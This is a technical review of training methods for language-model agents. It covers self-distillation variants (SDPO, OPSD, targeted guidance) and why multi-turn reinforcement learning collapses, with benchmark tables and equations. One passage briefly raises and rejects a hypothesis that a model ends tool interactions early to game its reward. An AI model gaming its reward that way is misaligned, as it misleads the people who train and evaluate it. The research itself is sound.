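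Learning from revisions partly protects against the first three problems because each revision is scored with a reward. If a false or misunderstood critique leads to a wrong answer, the update doesn't reinforce that answer. The reward doesn't expose the last problem, because a revision that relies on a hint can still be correct. Song and colleagues told the policy to write each revision as a fresh solution that didn't mention the critique, but the answer can still depend on what the critique revealed. Such revisions are unlikely without the critique, so importance weights would have reduced their influence. Leaving out the weights made training more stable but removed that protection.

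## When self-distillation from feedback fails

An agent whose teacher already knows which file has the bug can learn to guess instead of searching. Models that reason in words do something similar to searching when they write "Wait" or "maybe", go back over a step and sometimes find a mistake. A teacher that has read the solution has little need to do this. Kim, Luo and colleagues found in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) that training with SDPO can remove this habit and make the model worse at problems it hasn't seen.

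### How a confident teacher removes checking

Kim and colleagues gave 100 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length, and varied what else was in the prompt. Without any added text, the model had solved each problem in 12.5% to 50% of attempts. The researchers counted how often it used ten words that signal doubt, including "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "check".

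| In the prompt besides the problem | Score | Average tokens | Doubt words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A correct solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote after reading the full solution | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution with its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Self-distillation passes this confidence to the student one token at a time. If the student gives "Wait" a probability of 30% and the teacher gives it 3%, the update makes the word less likely, even in an attempt where it might have led the student to find a mistake. The student and teacher disagreed more about such words than about most. Their KL divergence averaged 0.076 across frequent tokens but reached 0.516 at "Hmm".

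Kim and colleagues tested whether confident answers make bad training data by fine-tuning the model on two sets of 800 correct answers. The model had written one set without help and the other after reading the full solution. Training on the unaided answers lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 55% to 51%, while training on the others lowered it to 20%. Wrong answers can't explain the difference, but the answers written after reading the solution were also about one-sixth as long, so the test doesn't separate the effect of confidence from the effect of length.

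SDPO did similar damage. With a fixed teacher that saw the full solution, it lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40%, while GRPO raised accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%. Hiding the solution's reasoning from the teacher made the drop smaller but didn't eliminate it. Asking the teacher to express more uncertainty helped only slightly.

In a more direct test, Kim and colleagues used GRPO without a teacher. Whenever the model wrote one of the ten words, they set that token's advantage to −0.5 or lower, even in correct answers. The answers became shorter and the scores fell, though by less than under SDPO. This supports the idea that losing the words does harm, but penalising any ten common words might also hurt a model. A run that penalised equally common neutral words would be a useful control.

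Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) offer further evidence in *Rebellious Student*. They used the teacher only to set each token's weight within GRPO. On correct answers, their method gives extra weight to tokens that are more likely under the student than under the teacher, which often include "wait", "another" and "consider". An existing method instead favours the teacher's choices, such as "conclude" and "final". Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 39.4% across six mathematics benchmarks with extra weight on the student's choices, 35.2% with plain GRPO and 33.2% with extra weight on the teacher's choices.

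### Why SDPO did well elsewhere

The first SDPO results showed both higher accuracy and shorter answers, mainly in programming and chemistry. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between those results and their own to how varied the tasks were. The programming test reused the small set of training problems, and the chemistry set had 2,400 questions of only six types. In their own experiments, they trained the model on about 14,000 different mathematics problems and tested it on other problems.

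They tested this by training Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 problems. With 128 or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind GRPO. On unseen problems, SDPO hurt performance most when it had trained on the fewest problems, despite the high training scores in those runs. A model that sees the same few problems repeatedly can learn their answers, so it can do without checking.

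In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the programming experiment with half the problems held out. They trained three models for 200 steps with four random seeds each.

| Change in accuracy on unseen problems | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 points | −2.5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 points | −0.5 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 points | −9.9 points |

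They also reproduced the original result. On the training problems, SDPO was ahead of GRPO at 80 steps, about where the first comparison ended, and most of its gain carried over to tests not used in training. GRPO overtook SDPO on these problems after about 160 steps with both Qwen3 models, but not with Olmo. The two papers therefore agree that SDPO leads early in training on the problems it trains on, but the new split shows that this lead doesn't carry over to new problems.

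In science and tool use, the test questions were new but of the same kind as the training questions. After 200 steps, Qwen3-8B averaged 66.1% with SDPO and 67.0% with GRPO. SDPO kept a clear lead in chemistry (77.7% against 68.9%) but did much worse on tool use (53.5% against 66.3%). Training on any one science subject with SDPO lowered average accuracy on the other four domains by 7.1 to 16.6 points, whereas GRPO raised it by about 1 point. The pattern reversed for training on tool use, where SDPO slightly improved accuracy on the other domains and GRPO slightly lowered it.

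Adhinarta and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each method's first update and the update GRPO would make on the held-out problems. A value of 1 means the two updates have the same direction, and a negative value means that a small enough step should make held-out performance worse. For Qwen3-8B in programming, GRPO's update scored +0.12 and SDPO's scored −0.17. SDPO's updates also varied far less from seed to seed, so they were consistently in the wrong direction. The result was less clear for Qwen3-14B, where SDPO scored 0.01 with an error of 0.11.

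### Gains that don't come from the solution

A related method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), uses a fixed teacher that reads a reference solution. Its published results came from Qwen3 models, which can either reason at length before answering (thinking mode) or answer directly. Only the teacher was in thinking mode, so it differed from the student in both its mode and its access to the solution.

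Adhinarta and colleagues separated them. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it without thinking mode, where it had averaged 19.3% on three competitions.

| Teacher's prompt | Teacher in thinking mode | Teacher answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| Solution to a different problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |

The gain came from the teacher's thinking mode, and the solution added nothing. The student had learned to write out the long reasoning that it could already produce in thinking mode. These runs also show that the cosine measure, which captures the direction of the first small update, doesn't reliably predict where training will end. OPSD's first update scored about −0.16 on mathematics, yet with a thinking teacher the finished student was 14 to 25 points better.

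In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) kept the teacher and student in the same mode in most experiments and found small gains under narrow conditions. Average math accuracy across five models rose by 0.9 points when training used only the first 256 tokens of each answer, but fell by 1.0 point with 1,024 tokens. In longer runs with two models, accuracy generally declined as training continued. Some of the stronger models made modest gains on coding with the 256-token limit but lost them with the 1,024-token limit.

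Sometimes it made little difference whether the feedback was correct. In one set of runs, the teacher for Qwen3-1.7B saw only a final answer. The student improved from 34.0% to 39.9% when that answer was right and to 42.2% when it was wrong in a consistent way. The teacher was reacting to having any answer in its prompt, and the student learned from that reaction.

OPSD's main attraction is that it needs little compute. For Qwen3-1.7B, 50 steps of OPSD took 0.66 GPU-hours and reached 38.0% accuracy, while GRPO took 114 GPU-hours and reached 37.1%. But for Qwen3-8B, OPSD lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 60.8%, and GRPO lowered it to 63.4%. A developer with a small model could reasonably try OPSD first, provided the tests use new problems.

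Lost hedging can't explain all of these failures. In most of Li and colleagues' matched-mode runs, accuracy fell while answers grew longer, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues saw. One possible reason is that training rarely included the part where an answer reaches its conclusion. The loss covered at most the first 1,024 tokens in the standard runs, while test answers often ran to about 20,000. Kim and colleagues allowed 20,480 tokens.

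### A teacher that shares the student's weights

The SDPO teacher is usually a running average of recent students, so what the student learns soon changes the teacher. This can form a loop, as an invented example shows. Suppose that having the solution always halves the teacher's odds of writing "Wait", and that the student matches the teacher after each step. The model starts with a 20% probability of writing "Wait", or odds of 0.25. With a fixed teacher, the student's odds drop to 0.125, a probability of 11%, and stay there. If the teacher's log-odds instead move 5% of the way towards the student's at each step, the teacher and student both become less and less likely to write "Wait", and after 100 steps the student writes it 0.4% of the time. If the teacher's log-odds move only 0.5% of the way at each step, the student writes it 8% of the time after 100 steps.

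Kim and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Updating the teacher at a rate of 5% shortened answers and reduced accuracy more than keeping it fixed did. But a fixed teacher also limits how much the student can learn. Once the student in the example reaches 11%, the loss is zero, even if the habit is useful and the student should keep learning it.

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this choice between a stale teacher and one that copies the student's noise. They tried teacher update rates from 0 (a fixed teacher) to 5%, and none was best for every task. For mathematics, 1% gave the best overall results and 5% the worst, while for tool use the fixed teacher did best. Entropy and the gap between teacher and student grew late in training with the faster-updating teachers but slowly shrank with the fixed one.

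They then tried updating the teacher only once every ten steps. The table shows the results after training on mathematics.

| Teacher | AIME | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 32.7% | 67.4% |
| Fixed | 56.4% | 71.9% |
| Replaced by the student every 10 steps | 57.5% | 72.9% |
| Moved 5% towards the student every step | 34.4% | 65.3% |
| Moved 40% towards the student every 10 steps | 55.0% | 71.8% |

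The last two teachers move about the same distance over ten steps, since $1-0.95^{10}=0.40$, but AIME accuracy differed by 20.6 points. The loop in the invented example can't explain this. In that loop, replacing the teacher every ten steps would halve its odds ten times in 100 steps, compared with five times at the 5% rate, yet full replacement gave the best results. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from chance fluctuations, which a continuously updated teacher copies from the student and then applies to every token of the next answers. Keeping the teacher fixed for ten steps gives the student a steady target.

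Occasional updates are therefore a sensible default, but the evidence comes from training on one subject. Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. The model trained using SDPO with a fixed teacher lost much of what it had learned. Its mathematics score fell from 56.4% to 34.4%, and its tool-use score ended at 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. The model trained using GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

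Wang and colleagues explain the forgetting by how far each training method moves the policy. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 20% of the time, solves it by method B 20% of the time, and fails 60% of the time. Of all the policies that succeed 80% of the time, the closest to the original uses each method 40% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.33. A teacher that has read a solution by method A might lead the student to use A 75% of the time and B 5%. That gives the same accuracy at a divergence of 0.70, about twice as far from the original. They prove that matching the teacher always moves the policy farther than that success rate requires, unless the teacher is already the closest policy that achieves it. More movement doesn't always mean more forgetting, but in their runs SDPO changed both the weights and the answers more than GRPO did.

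### Sudden collapse

Some runs failed outright. SDPO collapsed so early on Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base that *Rebellious Student* omits it from the detailed comparison for those models. In Wang and colleagues' sequence of four subjects, the performance of the version with the 5% update rate fell to nearly zero after the third subject.

Training can collapse even when the teacher is fixed. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on worked mathematics solutions, which raised its accuracy from 7.3% to 34.7%. When they then applied OPSD with a fixed teacher, accuracy fell to 2.0%. The share of properly formatted answers fell from 89% to 3%, and average response length more than doubled to 32,900 tokens. GRPO applied to the same fine-tuned model left accuracy at 33.7%.

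The finished Qwen3-4B release, which had much more training, lost only 4.4 points under OPSD. The same training sequence did less harm in coding, where a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 64.2% to 61.3%. The starting model and task therefore affect the outcome at least as much as the loss function does, and a developer can't assume that a recipe tested on a released model will work on an earlier checkpoint.

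### Feedback on the failing turn

In *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Frans, Rush and colleagues (2026) use self-distillation for a narrower purpose, to teach an agent specific habits while ordinary reinforcement learning improves its coding. They developed the method at the coding-tool company Cursor and at UC Berkeley.

Suppose a coding agent must end with a summary that includes a table, and leaves the table out. A judge marks the criterion as failed. The trainer inserts a fixed piece of feedback, such as a reminder to include a table, just before the final message and runs the model over that message again. The teacher's probabilities change mostly where a table could have begun. The full loss is

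$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{t\in F}\mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\ \Big\|\ \mathrm{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t,f_t)\big]\Big)$$

where $F$ is the set of turns that failed a criterion, $s_t$ is what the agent had seen before turn $t$, $f_t$ is the feedback and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the distillation. Turns that meet every criterion don't enter the second term. The GRPO reward also includes each criterion, so the agent still has a reason to keep a habit after the feedback stops. Before using a piece of feedback, the developers check that it improves the base model's average performance when it is in the prompt.

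The feedback in these experiments also avoids the main problem with showing the teacher a solution. "Include a table" is the same advice in every task, so the student can follow it without information that only the teacher has. Feedback that named the faulty line of code would have the same problem as a solution.

Frans and colleagues first taught an agent a new format for a search tool, with an extra setting for how many lines to return. The base model never used the format, even with an example in its prompt. With targeted guidance, the agent learned the format without losing coding performance. Only the tokens where the old and new formats differed received a strong signal, and the signal faded as the mistakes stopped.

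The main experiment trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on software problems with seven style criteria. The table gives the share of attempts that met four of the criteria at the end of training, followed by the share of coding tests passed.

| | GRPO with style rewards | Distillation without style rewards | Targeted guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Commands run | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
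| Suggested work | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Bolded text | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Coding pass rate | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Over all seven criteria, the averages were 0.37 for GRPO, 0.51 for distillation without style rewards and 0.80 for targeted guidance. The agent almost never met the Markdown criterion, so GRPO had nothing to learn from there. If the agent had a one-in-a-million chance of meeting a criterion by accident on each attempt, the chance of it happening even once in a run of 204,800 attempts would be only about 19%.

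The pass rate of 0.33 matched that of a run with no style training. Its standard deviation over the last 32 steps was about 0.05, so the experiment rules out a large loss of coding ability but not a loss of one or two percentage points. In three other methods, the teacher wrote replacement turns and the agent was trained to assign them higher probability. Their pass rates were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.14, which supports re-scoring the agent's own turns instead.

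A harder test required the agent to write a status report as a poem at every turn. Agents trained with GRPO never learned to do this, while those trained with targeted guidance did, with little loss in coding. When Frans and colleagues removed the reward for poems from targeted guidance, the agent learned to write them but did not keep doing so reliably, and its coding got worse. Coding also got worse when they applied feedback to every turn, including those that already had a poem. This fits the argument in *Rebellious Student* that a teacher does harm when it corrects choices that were already good.

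Cursor used a version of these techniques for Composer 2.5, which is not a Qwen model. The published experiments concern style and tool formats, so they don't show how much the techniques contributed to Composer 2.5 or whether the techniques would improve an agent's problem-solving.

### The warning before a collapse

Targeted guidance can still fail if $\lambda$ is too high. In Frans and colleagues' runs with a strong distillation signal, the style scores rose quickly at first, but then entropy spiked and outputs grew longer. Soon afterwards the pass rate collapsed, and then the style scores did too. With lower values of $\lambda$, the model learned the style more slowly, but training stayed stable.

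Some rise in entropy is normal when an agent learns something new. For example, if its chance of starting a table goes from 0.1% to 50%, the entropy of that choice rises from 0.01 to 0.69 nats. Frans and colleagues treat a sharp spike as the danger sign. They suggest that it happens because the student and teacher share weights, so when the student becomes less certain, the teacher does too, which then makes the student even less certain.

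A developer can therefore lower $\lambda$ or return to an earlier checkpoint when entropy and length both start to rise steeply. But this check would miss the loss of hedging. In Kim and colleagues' runs, SDPO lowered the entropy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 0.38 to 0.25 and shortened its answers while accuracy fell. Entropy can be misleading in ordinary reinforcement learning too, so a developer using self-distillation should watch for sharp changes in either direction and regularly test the agent on new problems.

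### Whether to train on the reasoning

An agent often writes private reasoning before it sends a message or calls a tool, and the loss can include or leave out those tokens. Frans and colleagues found that including them was essential for stability. Scores rose steadily when the loss included the reasoning, but without it the agent improved on some style criteria while getting worse on others. The agent's reasoning before its final message suggests a likely cause. It didn't mention style when the loss left out the reasoning tokens, but when they were included, the agent wrote reminders such as "format this nicely with proper markdown" and could keep track of several at once.

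Wang and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics and science, where adding the reasoning to SDPO's loss lowered performance. In mathematics, it also made answers longer and raised entropy. They argue that long reasoning contains many detours and mistaken claims that have little to do with whether the final answer is right, and that distillation reinforces these along with the useful steps. Including the reasoning helped on tool use, where it is short and follows a fixed structure.

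Leaving out the reasoning may also explain why the two studies of SDPO in mathematics conflict. With a fixed teacher, Wang and colleagues raised AIME accuracy from 32.7% to 56.4%, while Kim and colleagues saw large losses. Kim and colleagues distilled the reasoning, whereas Wang and colleagues' standard version did not, so it did not directly discourage the words of doubt within it. The studies also differ in other ways, and this explanation can't account for the drop from 25% to 23% in Kim and colleagues' run on Qwen3-8B without thinking mode, which had no separate reasoning to leave out.

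The content of the feedback probably matters as much as the length of the reasoning. A reminder about style belongs in the agent's reasoning, because the agent can write the same reminder for itself in the next task. But feedback that reveals a solution makes the teacher sure of steps that the student has no way to be sure of. Nobody has yet tested these two explanations separately. A test could apply targeted guidance to long mathematical reasoning, with and without the reasoning in the loss, using feedback about style in some runs and feedback that reveals part of the solution in others. If length is the problem, including the reasoning in the loss should do harm with both kinds of feedback, but if the problem is what the teacher knows, it should do harm only when the feedback reveals part of the solution.

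## Collapse in training over many turns

Like self-distillation, ordinary reinforcement learning on long agent tasks often collapses, even when the reward is correct.

### What a collapse looks like

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARLArena*, recorded a typical case on the household tasks of ALFWorld. Two variants of GRPO improved faster than the standard version until about step 130. Then their gradients and KL divergence rose sharply, the share of properly formatted actions dropped, and the success rate fell steeply. *RAGEN-2* counts a run as collapsed if success on validation tasks ever falls below 1%.

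*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a collapse under a reward that the collapsed outputs couldn't get. The agents handled requests that needed several tool calls, and a program gave a reward of 1 only if the calls and the final state of the simulated system both matched a reference solution. Qwen3-1.7B solved 12.5% of the test tasks before training with GRPO and 1.5% afterwards. The reward fell too, whereas an agent that hacks its reward keeps it high.

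### Reasoning that ignores the task

Some collapses are harder to see because the outputs still read well. *RAGEN-2* builds on RAGEN, a framework from 2025 for training agents on simulated tasks such as the puzzle game Sokoban. It examines the reasoning that an agent writes before each action. Let $X$ be everything the agent has seen and $Z$ the reasoning it writes. Information theory splits the total variety of the reasoning into two parts:

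$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

The conditional entropy $H(Z\mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning varies across repeated runs on the same input, and is what the usual entropy monitors estimate. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. In template collapse, the conditional entropy stays high while the mutual information falls towards zero. For example, a coding agent might have a hundred ways of writing that it will look for the root cause, but use the same ones whatever the bug is.

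To estimate the mutual information, the researchers have the model score each piece of reasoning under every input in the batch, including inputs the reasoning wasn't written for. Here is an invented example with two Sokoban puzzles and one piece of reasoning for each.

| Log-probability of the reasoning | Given puzzle 1 | Given puzzle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy agent's reasoning for puzzle 1 | −20 | −26 |
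| Healthy agent's reasoning for puzzle 2 | −27 | −21 |
| Collapsed agent's reasoning for puzzle 1 | −20 | −20.1 |
| Collapsed agent's reasoning for puzzle 2 | −20.9 | −21 |

The estimate of conditional entropy uses only the scores under the right puzzle, and it is 20.5 for both agents. The estimate of mutual information compares each of those scores with the average probability over all $P$ inputs in the batch:

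$$\hat I=\text{average of}\left[\log p(z_i\mid x_i)-\log\frac1P\sum_j p(z_i\mid x_j)\right]$$

This gives 0.69 for the healthy agent and 0.00 for the collapsed one. A cruder measure is how many pieces of reasoning are most probable given the puzzle they were written for. The count is two out of two for the healthy agent and one out of two for the collapsed agent, which is what guessing would achieve. Most versions in *RAGEN-2* also divide each score by the number of tokens.

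The estimate can't exceed $\log P$, which is 0.69 for two inputs and 2.08 for eight. It also measures only whether the reasoning matches its input, so an agent that copied out the puzzle and then ignored it would get a high score.

The researchers varied the KL penalty, the entropy bonus and a filter on the training data, then compared success with measures of mutual information and entropy across the runs. The best measure of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, while the correlations for the entropy measures were between −0.11 and −0.14. In runs without the filter, mutual information also fell before success did, so it could serve as an early warning.

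Other results in the same paper are less favourable. In a comparison of 12 training settings on Sokoban, the run with the highest share of correctly matched reasoning (91%) peaked at 16% success and then collapsed. The most successful run peaked at 45% and had the lowest share of matched reasoning (36%). Across all 12 settings, the rank correlation between matching and peak success works out at about −0.16. These figures come from the step where each run did best, so they don't test the early warning, but they suggest that a developer shouldn't choose between training methods by mutual information alone.

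### Weak rewards and constant penalties

*RAGEN-2* explains template collapse by a contest within each update. One part of the update comes from the rewards. The rest comes from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, which act on every attempt in the same way whatever the task is. For an input $x$, the part that comes from rewards has a limited size:

$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2}$$

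This holds because $g_{\text{task}}$ is an average of advantages multiplied by gradients, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its size is at most the product of their root mean squares. Suppose the root mean square of the gradients is 1 and the KL and entropy terms contribute 0.1. If the rewards for a task have a standard deviation of 0.5, the reward part can be up to five times as large as the other terms, but if the standard deviation is 0.02, it is at most a fifth of their size. Many updates with such a small reward part would move the reasoning in a direction unrelated to the task.

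*RAGEN-2* proves that an agent that drifts only partway, replacing its reasoning with a shared template a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, keeps at most a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the original mutual information.

The researchers sorted the training inputs into six groups by reward variance and measured both parts of the gradient in each group. The reward part grew steadily from the lowest group to the highest, while the KL and entropy part stayed flat. They then trained four agents on Sokoban, each on a different quarter of the inputs. The agent trained on the highest-variance quarter reached 21.1% success, and the others reached 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. The measure of mutual information fell from 0.95 to 0.73 in the same order.

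These results support the claim that low-variance inputs make poor training data. They don't show that the KL and entropy terms cause the harm, because inputs whose attempts all earn the same reward would teach the agent little whatever the explanation. Training on the lowest-variance quarter of inputs with both terms switched off would test the explanation directly. An appendix to *RAGEN-2* suggests the opposite, since mutual information fell sharply in the run with no intervention but stayed stable in runs that used KL or entropy regularisation.

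### Filtering by reward variance

Whatever causes the collapse, the remedy is to rank the inputs by the variance of their rewards after each round of attempts and keep the top ones until they account for 90% of the total variance. If four puzzles have variances of 6, 3, 0.8 and 0.2, the first two account for 9 of the total 10, so the update uses only those. In one Sokoban run, the filter kept an average of 3.2 puzzles out of 8. DAPO uses a milder filter that drops only the groups in which every attempt earned the same reward.

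With PPO and Qwen2.5-3B, filtering raised peak success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%. On FrozenLake, a walk across slippery ice with holes in it, success rose from 67.0% to 77.9%. Scores hardly changed on two mathematics tasks, where the model already scored above 90%. With GRPO, filtering raised success on Sokoban from 12.1% to 21.1% but lowered it on FrozenLake from 70.9% to 67.9%. Filtering also shortened training steps by 26% to 41% in a test on Sokoban, because fewer attempts entered the gradient calculation.

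The size of the benefit is uncertain. In *RAGEN-2*, the gain for the same model on Sokoban ranges from 3 to about 20 points across experiments that divided the 128 attempts per step among the puzzles in different ways. Most of the figures are also peak values, so they reflect how well the agent learned more than whether it later collapsed. In the comparison of 12 settings, which does record collapse, the unfiltered run collapsed and the run with the variance filter didn't.

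Filtering by reward variance works poorly when the variance comes from chance. When the researchers made a growing share of the moves in FrozenLake random, the filter's advantage lasted until half the moves were random and disappeared at 80%. The filter also fails when every input has about the same variance, because it then discards data without any benefit. To check for this before training, the researchers suggest dividing the standard deviation of the variances by their mean. This ratio was 1.29 and 1.16 in two settings where filtering helped, and 0.33 in one where it lowered performance by 5 points. Three settings are too few to fix a threshold, but the check needs only one batch.

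### When control tokens take over

Unlike in template collapse, the agent's outputs in Hao and colleagues' runs became malformed. Tool-using models write special control tokens to mark the start and end of each tool call and the end of each turn, and the surrounding software relies on these tokens to run the tools.

Hao and colleagues sorted outputs into valid tool calls, ordinary answers, answers with stray tool-call markers, and collapsed outputs that were almost entirely markers. At the start of its GRPO run, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct produced valid calls and ordinary answers. Later, fragments of tool-call markers appeared in the middle of its answers. By the end, it mostly opened a tool call and immediately ended its turn. At that point every attempt in a group earns a reward of 0, so the agent is unlikely to recover.

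The study shows which tokens the updates made more probable, but not why. In an appendix, Hao and colleagues suggest that the model ends the interaction early to raise its reward or avoid penalties. However, the reward they describe has no penalties, and an empty call earns nothing.

Training broke the agent's use of Qwen's usual format for tool calls but left most of its ability to choose tools. Hao and colleagues tested the collapsed agent on ACEBench, a tool-use benchmark with its own call format. In Qwen's format, the agent scored 0 and the untrained model scored 31.6. In ACEBench's format, they scored 24.75 and 26.00. But both models scored 0 on the multi-turn tasks in ACEBench's format, so the test can't show whether any skill at long tasks survived.

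The researchers then tried several ways of combining GRPO with correct solutions. The table gives average scores on the tool-use benchmark BFCL after training on 300 of its questions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| GRPO alone | 0 | 1.5 |
| Imitation of correct solutions | 16.75 | 20.0 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0 |
| GRPO with one correct solution among every eight attempts | 1.5 | 0 |
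| GRPO with a hint for two of every eight attempts | 0 | 0.75 |
| GRPO alternating with imitation on failed tasks | 20.0 | 23.25 |
| The same, with written analyses of the attempts added | 25.75 | 19.5 |

Mixing the help into the GRPO updates failed for both models, while alternating between GRPO and imitation worked for both. One likely reason is that GRPO, unlike imitation, assumes that the current policy wrote every attempt in response to the question alone. The inserted solutions came from elsewhere, and the hinted attempts were responses to a longer prompt that the update left out.

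The methods compared also differed in other ways. The standard learning rate for imitation was ten times the one for GRPO, and Hao and colleagues suggest that a shared learning rate may explain why the mixed methods were unstable. The written analyses came from another model, GPT-5 mini. The two alternating methods were stable and kept one format working, but in ACEBench's own format they lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score from 26.0 before training to 8.75 and 12.0.

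### Ruling out causes of a crash

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B to reason at length on WebShop, but training repeatedly crashed. They tried to find the cause by elimination. Removing the division by the standard deviation of rewards didn't help, nor did removing the KL penalty. Using more shopping tasks per batch, with fewer attempts at each, only delayed the crash.

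They also concluded that entropy collapse was probably not the main cause, because the rewards within each group stayed spread out. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns rewards, not the policy's entropy. WebShop responds the same way to the same actions, so varied rewards show that the agent's actions varied, but its reasoning could still have become repetitive.

Li and colleagues instead blame two features of GRPO, which gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage and estimates that advantage from a few noisy attempts. They returned to PPO, where a second network predicts future reward. The usual version makes a prediction at every token. Theirs makes one before each turn, and in its simplest form gives the whole turn the advantage

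$$A_n=r_n+\gamma V(s_{n+1})-V(s_n)$$

where $V$ is the prediction, $s_n$ is everything the agent has seen before turn $n$, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward ten turns away keeps 90% of its value. If the discount applied to each token instead, a reward 2,000 tokens away would keep about two billionths.

Treating a turn as one action also makes clipping stricter. The probability ratio for a turn is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If 100 tokens each become 0.3% more likely, the turn becomes 35% more likely. This exceeds PPO's limit of 20%, so the update stops, even though each token's change is far below the limit.

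| Average reward | GRPO | PPO by token | PPO by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Both versions of PPO avoided the WebShop crash, and the turn-level version scored only 0.01 higher, so the prediction network was probably the main reason training stayed stable. The larger variety of tasks may also have helped, since the PPO runs on WebShop used 256 different tasks per batch, compared with 16 for GRPO. The turn-level method made a clearer difference on Sokoban. Turning off the long reasoning was a simpler fix, which prevented the crash under GRPO and gave a much higher reward than either version of PPO achieved with reasoning.

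### Limits on the update

*ARLArena* is a broader comparison that aims to change one part of the training method at a time. Before comparing any methods, the researchers trained the agent to imitate its own successful attempts, then added a penalty for badly formatted outputs and a KL penalty. This preparation matters as much as the changes being compared, and on ALFWorld the three steps raised GRPO's success rate by 20.7, 7.3 and 18.1 points. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-4B after these steps.

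| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.4% | 57.7% | 83.9% |
| CISPO (looser clipping) | 54.4% | 54.7% | 26.0% |
| SAPO (looser clipping) | 25.2% | 52.1% | 30.3% |
| GSPO (clipping by whole response) | 78.6% | 72.5% | 82.2% |
| GiGPO (extra credit for single steps) | 81.1% | 56.6% | 82.7% |
| GRPO with filtering | 49.6% | 46.2% | 82.4% |
| GiGPO with filtering | 60.6% | 76.8% | 86.2% |
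| SAMPO | 92.7% | 77.7% | 88.9% |

CISPO and SAPO keep some of a token's gradient beyond the point where standard clipping would remove it, which may explain their fast start. They are also the two variants that collapsed on ALFWorld. GSPO clips based on the average change in token log-probability over a whole response, and its training stayed stable.

Wang and colleagues traced the collapse of SAPO to unsuccessful attempts that had already become unlikely. During the collapse, more and more tokens moved outside the usual limits, and most of them came from such attempts. The researchers then left these attempts out of the update once their probability had fallen too far, which raised ALFWorld success from 25.2% to 76.9% for SAPO and from 54.4% to 78.9% for CISPO. A stronger KL penalty raised SAPO only to 48.1% and lowered CISPO to 38.5%.

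This is unusually direct evidence, because the researchers removed one suspected cause and the collapse went away. A plausible mechanism is that an update that makes one token less likely must make others more likely, whether or not they are any good. However, standard GRPO already limits these updates, so the finding explains collapse under loose clipping better than it explains the crashes in *Turn-PPO*.

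GiGPO compares actions that different attempts took from the same state and adds the result to the usual advantage. It helped on ALFWorld but not on the other two tasks. Filtering out groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed made GRPO worse on all three tasks, whereas *RAGEN-2* found that its filter usually helped.

The format penalty may explain the conflict. Wang and colleagues point out that whole groups fail early in training because of format errors, and that the agent learns the right format from these groups. A filter based only on success discards them all, while one based on reward variance would keep any that mix properly and improperly formatted attempts, because the penalty would make their rewards differ. Running both filters in the same set-up would test this explanation.

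SAMPO combines GiGPO's advantages, filtering, and clipping by whole response. It has the highest success rate on all three tasks, although the caption of the paper's results table gives 74.1% for WebShop instead of 77.7%. Adding the clipping to GiGPO plus filtering raises the success rate by 32 points on ALFWorld but only 1 on WebShop and 3 on Sokoban. The main comparison doesn't include SAMPO without the filter, which would be worth testing because filtering lowered the success rates of both GRPO and GiGPO by more than 10 points on ALFWorld.

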